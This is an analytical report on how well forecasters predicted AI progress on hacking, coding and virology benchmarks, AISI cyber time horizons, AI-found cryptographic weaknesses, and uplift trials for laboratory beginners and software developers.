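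On SWE-bench Verified, the effect of o3 depends on which score is used as the starting point. OpenAI reported 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues did not accept that figure because o3 had five attempts at each problem and their rules allowed one. The best score under their rules had risen from 55% to 62% during December. The pace ratio is 0.78 counting from 55%, 0.73 from 62% and 0.56 from 71.7%, so it is below 1 in every case. On RE-Bench, the best known score barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.61.

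Nobody had published a Cybench score for o3 when the survey closed. The organisers gave respondents a starting figure of 35%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the best score so far. They learned later that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

The respondents would presumably have given higher forecasts if they had known that the start was 45%, so it is unfair to them to correct only the start, which raises the pace ratio to 2.2. A better guess applies the growth they expected, measured in log-odds, to the correct start. They expected a rise from 35% to 62%, which is 1.11 in log-odds, and the same rise from 45% leads to about 71%. Their error would then have been 11 points instead of 20, and the pace ratio about 1.4, close to the ratio for OSWorld. If the institute tested o1 under rules like the survey's,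 the wrong starting figure explains nearly half of the miss on Cybench, and the rest is no larger than the error on an ordinary computer-use test.

The survey's revenue question also used an outdated starting figure. It gave respondents a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Measured by a simple pace ratio, this was a worse miss than the one on Cybench. The panel that forecast time horizons in 2026 had the same problem, because the published record lagged behind the models.

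### Epoch AI's two explanations

Epoch AI looked for the causes of the Cybench miss in the written explanations of a few dozen respondents. Many had not extrapolated the trend in scores and just said that the benchmark seemed hard. Many also expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that did well on a hacking test would attract scrutiny.

The trend was hard to see, even for someone following the scores, because most of the publicly recorded gain in 2025 came in the last four months of the year. In spring, the best Cybench result on Princeton HAL, a leaderboard that runs many models on the same tests, was 25%. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists scores of 35% to 38% for the Claude models that Anthropic released between May and August, so the survey's forecast of 62% would have looked too high in August. The site then lists 55% for Claude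 Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September.

Part of the late rise came from Anthropic's decision to work directly on its models' hacking skills, which could not have been predicted from a trend line. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains that these skills had been by-products of general improvement until Sonnet 4.5, when a small research team worked specifically on making the model better at finding and fixing software flaws. The company avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, but finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and it raises Cybench scores.

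Developers publicized results that those respondents had expected them to keep secret. Anthropic advertised that its success rate on Cybench with ten attempts per task had doubled in about six months, from 35.9% to 76.5%, and presented this as good news for people who defend computer networks. The respondents' worry was still sensible, because the survey's outcome depended on what one company chose to publish. Anthropic's own figure of 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, settled the question. It is hard to tell how much this worry lowered the median, since more than 300 of the 345 people who answered gave no reasons.

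The 82% is uncertain by several points. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks, and counting the missing one as a failure gives 80%. In its report on the next model, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a score of 79% on 37 tasks. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, gives a later figure of 89% on 35 tasks. These scores give pace ratios between 1.6 and 2.0, so Cybench remains the largest of the five misses with any of them.

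Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On Cybench, 130 people gave a valid range, and 70% of those ranges included the actual score of 82%. The share of ranges that included the result was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 76.5% for FrontierMath. Many people whose central forecast for hacking was far too low therefore still considered a much higher score plausible, and respondents were only slightly overconfident on that test.

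### A statistical forecast of the same tests

In February 2025, a few weeks after the survey closed, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a statistical forecast for three of the same benchmarks. It applies one formula to all three, so it too allows errors to be compared across benchmarks without a change of forecaster. The formula doesn't depend on guesses about which tests are hard or what developers will publish.

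The method goes from a date to a score in two steps. The link between them is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. As in chess, a model gains rating points by winning such comparisons, and more of them for beating a strong opponent. The researchers first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the models that were the best available when they came out:

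z = c·t + d

Here t is the release date and z is the Elo rating. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score y between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

The researchers estimated the constants a, b, c and d from past data, with a separate a and b for each benchmark. For RE-Bench, they scaled the curve to level off at 1.67, their estimate of the highest possible score. To forecast, they put a future date into the first equation and the resulting rating into the second.

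Combining the two equations shows what the method assumes:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a·c·t + (a·d + b)

The left side is the log-odds of the score, and the right side is a straight line in time, so the log-odds on each benchmark rise by a constant amount every month. Using the Elo rating does not change that shape, but because many models have a rating, the researchers could estimate the general rate of improvement from more data than any single benchmark provides.

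They compared six versions of the method by using older models to predict the scores of newer ones, on 38 models and six established benchmarks. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points with Elo as the link, and 12.5 when scores were predicted directly from the release date. A version that replaced Elo with a summary of each model's scores on other benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the necessary scores. Some trials covered predictions only two months ahead, and none of the six benchmarks involved hacking, so the results gave little reason to trust a Cybench forecast for the following January.

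| Benchmark | Survey median, end of 2025 | Statistical forecast, January 2026 | Result, end of 2025 | Pace ratio of the statistical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | 0.81 |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% | 1.52 |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 2.8 |

The ratios for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench use the survey's starting scores, and the RE-Bench ratio uses 0.51, the highest score in the researchers' data. The first two forecasts are for well-tuned systems, while the RE-Bench forecast is based on tests in which METR made little effort to get the best performance from the models. Much of the RE-Bench error probably comes from that difference.

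On both coding and hacking, the formula's forecast was within four points of the survey respondents' and erred in the same direction. This weakens both of Epoch AI's explanations. The formula did extrapolate and took no account of secrecy, yet its Cybench forecast was only four points higher than the respondents' and still 16 points too low.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering. Reasoning models spread during 2025, which fits the result on Cybench but not the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high even though coding also benefits from reasoning. The formula assumes that every score can eventually reach 100%. At least one of the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had solved 87% of the problems when their results were pooled, so a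 forecast of 87% or 88% required a single model to solve about as many problems as all of them combined.

The starting level seems to have caused more of the Cybench error than the growth rate did. The researchers forecast 66% for January 2026 and expected 90% around December of that year, which implies that log-odds rise by about 0.14 a month. Extending that line backwards gives about 27% for January 2025, when o1 had already scored 45%. The line is this low partly because the researchers fitted the second step to all their models rather than only to the best. At the same monthly growth, a start of 45% in December 2024 leads to a little over 80% a year later, very close to the actual result. The calculation is rough, partly because the December 2026 date comes from a separate resampling of the data, but like the survey, it suggests that the forecasts relied on an outdated view of what models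 could already do.

### A hacking forecast that came close

One published forecast for Cybench was much more accurate. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), an April 2025 supplement to *AI 2027*, put the best score at 40% in December 2024, 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. Dean had helped to run the AI Digest survey, whose median was 62%. He also fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, so two forecasts based on the same kind of curve differed by 14 points for almost the same date.

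The scoring rules account for some of that difference. Dean's forecast was for the best model inside the leading company, released or not. The model could submit up to ten answers per task and learn after each one whether it was right, but its computing could not cost more than paying a person to do the same task. Apart from the cost limit, these rules are more generous than the survey's, which allowed a single attempt by a publicly reported system.

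No developer has published a score under exactly those rules. Opus 4.5 reached 82% in November 2025 with one attempt per task, and more attempts could only have raised that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gone from about 60% with one attempt to 76.5% with ten. The pace ratio is 1.05 if Opus 4.5 would have scored 82% under Dean's rules, and about 1.4 if it would have scored 95%. Dean's forecast was probably somewhat too low, but by less than the survey's.

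Dean had the advantage of writing about three months after the survey closed, and his starting figure of 40% was closer to the truth than 35%. The AI Futures Project badly overestimated coding, where its pace ratio in mid-2025 was only 0.19, and slightly underestimated hacking. Its forecasts were higher than most people's on both subjects, but its errors were in the same order as the survey's.

### Cybench passed 90% in February 2026

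Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 93% on Cybench with one attempt per task. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated and wrote that it had expected this from the trend in earlier scores. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess for 90% had been December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% ten months before their best guess and two months before the interval began. They had also expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% about nine months before Cybench, but at the end of 2025 the Cybench score was one percentage point higher.

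Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Counting the other three as failures would lower the score to 86%, so a strict forecaster could argue that it had not yet passed 90%. By April, Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic still used, on every attempt. Dean had forecast 100% for December.

AI models also reached the RE-Bench milestone early. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1, equal to the expert's solution, around December 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed it by the end of 2025. That result fell inside their interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The hacking result fell outside its interval because they were far more certain about hacking than about machine learning research.

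Cybench can't measure any further progress, so Epoch AI has combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the index's trend. Someone who had extended that trend in a straight line would have expected a model that good to arrive about seven months later than it did, even with up-to-date scores from many tests.

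## Forecasts of expert-level virology and longer hacking tasks

Outdated information about existing models caused much of the error in the Cybench forecasts and probably even more of the error in the virology forecasts.

### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

The virology forecasters were predicting results on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, published in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, that the organisations developed with 57 virologists. Many came from obscure problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the questions describe a laboratory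 problem and ask which factors the researcher should change.

The researchers tested virologists on questions from their own specialties that they had not helped to write or review. With internet access, the virologists averaged 22.1%. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. The 94% figure is fairer because it compares o3 with each virologist on the same questions, while 43.8% is its score on the whole test.

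The test leaves out openly hazardous material and covers only one exchange at a time. A high score shows that a model can give good advice about a failed experiment, but not that a user could carry it out or that the model could guide someone through weeks of work.

Models have since moved further ahead of specialists on this kind of question. SecureBio built a similar test about human pathogens, on which a score of 31% exceeds that of the median expert answering questions in their own field. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model tested scored between 48.3% and 61%.

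### What the experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, but the institute chose the experts for their knowledge of biology rather than AI. The institute collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

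Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again thirteen times, each time supposing that tests in the first quarter of 2026 had shown that AI had a different capability. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% initially and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the VCT.

These two numbers also imply something about how likely the experts thought the capability was. Let E be the epidemic and C the capability. A consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy:

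P(E) = P(C) × P(E if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(E if not C)

If P(E) is 0.3% and P(E if C) is 1.5%, P(C) is at most 20%, and it is that high only if the epidemic could never happen without the capability. If the risk without the capability is 0.2%, P(C) is about 8%. This is only a rough check, because medians across a group do not have to satisfy the equation exactly. But it agrees with the participants' direct answers about timing. The median participant expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, so most must have thought it unlikely by early 2026.

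In April 2025, SecureBio and the institute found that o3 already matched the top team. TIME reported this as a possible fivefold rise in the risk of a human-caused pandemic, which the experts' answers do not quite support. Someone who expects a capability after 2030 but must suppose that it arrives by early 2026 will probably imagine very rapid progress in AI generally, including other dangerous abilities. The 1.5% may include the risk from those abilities. Some experts might have raised their estimates by less if they had learned that existing models could pass the test and that it was easier for AI than they had assumed.

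The estimates for other capabilities are another reason for caution. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly lower than the 1.5% for success on a written test, even though making a live virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about viruses is. The difference is small and could be noise, but it suggests that the experts could recognize these capabilities as dangerous but couldn't rank them reliably.

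The outcome in 2028 will not settle which estimate was better, because even if the true risk is 1.5%, there is a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic that year. The institute planned to ask the same experts again, which would at least show whether they raised their estimates as they had said they would.

### Did they misjudge the future or the present?

The participants predicted a date at least five years too late, although they made the forecast only two to four months before the result. They had less information than the people who underestimated progress on the mathematics benchmark MATH in 2021, who knew the best score when they started.

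The forecasters did not know that SecureBio was testing AI systems on the VCT, according to TIME. The results came out only after the survey had closed, so the forecasters had to infer the state of the art from other tests.

Existing models already did well on the virology test. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the virologists, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and OpenAI's o1 89%. All three were publicly available by the time the survey opened or soon after. eWeek lists a score of 33.6% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than halfway from the virologists' average of 22.1% to o3's 43.8%. The increase from 33.6% to 43.8% took about six months.

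A participant who had seen these scores could still have doubted that AI would match a top team in 2025, since a team can combine its members' knowledge. But they would have found it hard to justify a date after 2030. Most of the error therefore seems to come from participants not knowing what existing models could do.

Some of the error may also have come from overestimating virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* measured human performance after collecting the forecasts, according to its abstract, so participants had to guess the score AI would need to match. That score was the best of five teams' results, which is higher than a typical team's and tends to rise as more teams take part. Someone who overestimated the top team, imagining it would answer 80% of the questions correctly, could have correctly expected AI to reach 44% in 2025 and still have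 answered "after 2030".

Other available evidence pointed to strong models. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons, o1 scored around 87% and human experts 60%. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first beat biologists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended questions at the start of 2024. But the weapons test covered theory, and a biologist could reasonably have thought that practical troubleshooting would take AI much longer. Cai argues that biology scores have followed the same trends as scores in other subjects. A forecaster who assumed this in 2024 would have expected the gap between theory and troubleshooting to close quickly.

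The superforecasters were not noticeably better than the experts. Both groups expected the capabilities to take until around 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably reached a second of the thirteen capabilities, which is strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. It is too early to score most of the forecasts for the others.

### How long a hacking task can AI finish?

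The AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tracks time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software. Its tasks are self-contained, like those in Cybench, and require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI has timed people on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

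AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the newest models can do more than these results show.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if D is eight months, and 5.9-fold if D is 4.7 months.

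In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when models that reason at length first appeared. Leaving out any one model keeps the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The revision probably reflects both faster progress and a change in measurement. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. It described growth in task length from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, a period that includes nearly two years before reasoning models. Experts estimated the report's task lengths, while AISI's later analysis used some measured times. AISI does not say how much of the change came from each cause.

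Then two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either curve implied. Someone who started from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 and applied the eight-month doubling time would have expected about 27 minutes six months later, or 39 minutes with the 4.7-month doubling time. These projections are rough, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the fitted curve. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more, on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

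It is hard to tell how far above, because these models' success barely fell even on the longest task, which takes a person about 12 hours. Their horizons could be somewhat longer than that task or many times longer. AISI also has very few human timings for its six longest tasks, so an error in their estimated lengths could shift the result considerably.

### A trend line is not a forecast

AISI calls its curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law." It did not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The change from 8 to 4.7 months is therefore not a forecasting error by AISI, but anyone who had used the earlier curve as a forecast would have underestimated later progress.

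That person's pace ratio is 8/4.7, or 1.7, because over T months the old curve gives T/8 doublings and the new one gives T/4.7. The same calculation is possible for two other series, one for hacking and one for software. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a separate hacking study by the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten professional security experts. For software, AISI calculated a recent doubling time from METR's data.

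| Series | Earlier or longer-run doubling time | Doubling time in recent years | Pace ratio if someone had extended the older trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | 8 months | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 1.7 |
| Lyptus, hacking | 9.8 months since 2019 | 5.7 months since 2024 | 1.7 |
| METR, software | About 7 months, 2019–2025 | 4.2 months since late 2024 | 1.7 |

On this measure, extending the old trend would have been about as wrong for software as for hacking. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, respondents underestimated progress on Cybench and overestimated it on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The time-horizon comparison avoids one problem with that survey because a time horizon, unlike a percentage score, has no fixed maximum, although the tasks used to measure it can still become too easy.

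The three ratios are not independent evidence, because many of the same models appear in each series, METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, and reasoning models raised all the results at about the same time. The older figures also cover different periods, each of which overlaps with the recent period it is compared with. A forecaster using only data from before late 2024 might have found an even slower trend and made a larger error.

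The figures in the table leave out Mythos Preview. Including it shortens the METR doubling time only slightly, to 4 months, but the model was well above the trend on AISI's tasks. AI hacking ability may have started to improve faster than software ability in April 2026. The difference could also come from AISI's small number of long tasks, which might happen to suit these models.

### Tests after the short tasks became too easy

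AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks, in which a model must plan and carry out many steps in sequence. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks had no active defences, and the models started with access to them, so these results do not show how often an attack on a defended company would succeed.

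The newer version of Mythos Preview performed noticeably better than the one AISI had already tested, which makes forecasting harder. A forecaster who counts only new model releases will miss improvements like this, and a question about what "Mythos Preview" can do could have different answers a few weeks apart.

In mid-2026, AISI published a comparison with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these, GLM-5.2, released that June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on the short hacking tasks and the previous November's Claude Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Forecasting when criminals will be able to use a hacking ability without a developer's restrictions therefore requires predicting this delay as well as progress at the leading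 companies. If the doubling time and the delay both shorten, using the older value of either will make the forecast too late.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program's code will not remove them. They do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and which governments had already adopted to guard against future quantum computers. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before the announcement and are keeping their methods secret. Both now plan to switch their own systems to the post-quantum standards by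 mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

No registered forecast seems to have covered this event, though several covered related ones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 106 forecasters gave a 5% chance in answer to the user uganda's question about one of the most widely used ciphers, *Will AES-256 be publicly broken by 2040?* On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Which arrives first* links to a market giving a 16% chance that mathematics done by or with AI will break the same cipher before quantum computers do. Another Manifold market, *Will the prime factors of RSA-1024 be known by 2030?*, gives a 21% chance that someone will publish a factor of a particular 1,024-bit number, found by any method. Manifold's *What will break Bitcoin's secp256k1 cryptography first, if broken before 2030?*, which has had almost no trading, gives 11% to a mathematical breakthrough that runs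 on ordinary computers.

The December announcement settles none of these four questions, which all concern a complete or public break. Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses, which can be much less serious, and did not name the algorithms, publish a factor or recover a Bitcoin key.

An earlier result shows how large the difference can be. The newsletter Cryptopolitan reported in August that Anthropic's Mythos had found a pattern in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. An attack on HAWK-256, a small version meant for testing, now takes about 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, and a large server can recover a key in under four hours. For HAWK-512, a version people might use, the number of operations fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, but the attack is still far too much work for any computer. A forecast that AI would find a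 weakness in HAWK-512 would therefore have been right, but not a forecast that AI would break it.

Someone who knew of the August results could also reasonably have thought AI more likely to find flaws in cryptography already in use. According to Cryptopolitan, Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 200 to 800 an attack on a seven-round version of AES that no one had improved since 2013. This did not threaten full AES, which uses at least ten rounds, and Anthropic says the weaknesses announced in December are unrelated to its work on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind HAWK.

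Other forecasts about broken encryption concerned quantum computers. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) quotes odds from the betting site Polymarket of 3% that a quantum computer would derive a Bitcoin key by the end of 2026, and 16% by the end of 2027. Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm* (2020) gives a median date of January 2040 for a quantum computer to factor one of a published list of large numbers. These forecasts may turn out to be accurate, but a bank that relied on them to decide when to replace its encryption would have considered only one of the ways that encryption could fail.

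Even a well-aimed question would have been hard to write. Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether AI would find a new weakness in widely used cryptography by the end of the year. The answer is yes, assuming the companies' "recent months" do not reach back into 2025. But if the question had also asked for the month, only the companies and the government could have scored the answers, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. Forecasters would probably have had to use the announcement date, which depended on consultations with the government as well as on what the models could do.

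No one gave the cryptographic discoveries a probability, so counting them as an underestimate would be wrong. But leaving them out may make forecasters seem better at foreseeing hazards than they were, since people tend to write questions about dangers they have already thought of. The record also leaves out dangers that people worried about but never formally forecast, and that never appeared, so it is not obvious which way the missing cases would change the overall result.

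## Forecasts of how much AI would help people do the work

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's virology survey underestimated AI, but those in its later survey about beginners in a real laboratory overestimated it.

### The Active Site trial

The later survey concerned a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve and left them to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

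The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. They stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9.

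With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants assuming much higher success rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group.

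| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

They expected AI to help most with DNA and least with cells, but the opposite happened. The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any single task, though the difference for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, with 80% of those who had AI succeeding, compared with 62.5% of those who didn't. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

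There are other signs of a modest benefit. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they pooled the three core tasks with two simpler ones, measuring liquids and measuring RNA, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped somewhat, but the trial can't establish that it did.

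### Errors about beginners and errors about AI

Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks. Their error about the AI group has two parts:

error about the AI group = error about the internet group + error about AI's effect

For the full sample, the forecast for the AI group was 27 and the actual result was 5.2, an overestimate of 21.8 points. Misjudging beginners' skill accounts for 5.4 of those points, which is the error in the forecast for the internet group. Misjudging AI's effect accounts for the other 16.4, which is the forecast difference between the groups minus the actual difference.

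| Forecasters (medians) | Internet only | With AI | Error about beginners | Error about AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 5.4 points | 16.4 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 1.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 23.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

About three-quarters of the full sample's error came from expecting too much of AI, whereas two-thirds of the virologists' error came from expecting too much of beginners, perhaps because people who do this work every day find it easy. These fractions are approximate, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences people expected.

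Chance could account for the full sample's error about beginners. Its forecast of 12% implied about nine successes among 76 people. Five succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14%. The virologists' forecast of 30% is far outside that range. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the errors about the AI group, where four of 77 people succeeded. The interval there is about 2% to 13%, and all three median forecasts are above it. The forecast effects of 15, 8 and 10 points are also all above the upper end of the trial's interval, +6.9 points, though the superforecasters' 8 is only just above it.

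The result is different if uplift is measured as a ratio. AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 according to the full sample's medians, by 2 according to the superforecasters' and by 1.33 according to the virologists'. The trial's 95% interval for this ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three. Using the pooled data, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply. The virologists may therefore have been the best at predicting how much AI multiplies beginners' chances, even though they were the worst at predicting how often beginners would succeed. There were only 17 virologists, so this could easily be luck.

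The superforecasters did best overall. Of the 15 most accurate respondents across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the groups usually kept the same order when Parry and colleagues resampled the data. Low expectations helped the superforecasters here, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had done worse than specialists on AI benchmarks because they expected less progress.

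### What forecasters expect from a repeat

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the results and answered again. Most lowered their forecasts for future versions of the trial. The new median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat in 2026 with newer models, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. Nobody seems to have published a repeat by early December 2026, so it is too early to score these forecasts.

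The respondents may have overcorrected. They had expected 27% of beginners to succeed with mid-2025 models, and now expected 7% to succeed with models a year newer. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than succeeded in 2025. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a range of about one participant. That range measures how closely the respondents agreed rather than how certain each of them was, but the trial's four successes are weak grounds for such close agreement. A repeat of the same size could not easily show whether 7% or 11% was closer to the truth, since the difference is only about three people.

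The trial had a smaller effect on their estimates of danger. The median probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The change may have been small partly because the question included accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with whether AI helps beginners. But the respondents did consider such trials relevant. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

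### The same generation of models helped much more on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on biology problems that can be solved entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer coding or design task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

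With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI. With AI they scored 27.7%, which was higher than the experts' average.

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models in one study cannot explain much of the contrast. The tasks differed much more than the participants did. A forecast that AI would multiply success by 2.25 in both studies would have been too low for the computer tasks and probably too high for the laboratory tasks.

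AI did not help with one of the computer tasks, a long virology design problem on which the scores were 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key research paper, so AI could not help by finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. Still, forecasters of uplift need to consider what people have without AI, because a good paper or a clear video can provide much of the help a model would.

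### Software developers and the forecasts of a speed-up

If people overestimate AI's help only when they are thinking about dangers, the error should disappear in ordinary work. It did not disappear in METR's trial of experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The effect they measured was:

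S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. The researchers also consulted 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who knew the details of the trial and could earn money for accurate forecasts. The economists forecast a 39% reduction, and the machine learning experts forecast 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

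The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, though they forecast fairly well how long each task would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, both with and without AI. They were still wrong about AI's effect after finishing the work, when they estimated that it had saved them 20% of their time.

By late 2025 AI was probably saving developers time. METR (2026) began a second study that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour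 to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. If the returning developers' 18% is about right, the original forecast of 24% was wrong when the developers made it but may have been nearly right within a year.

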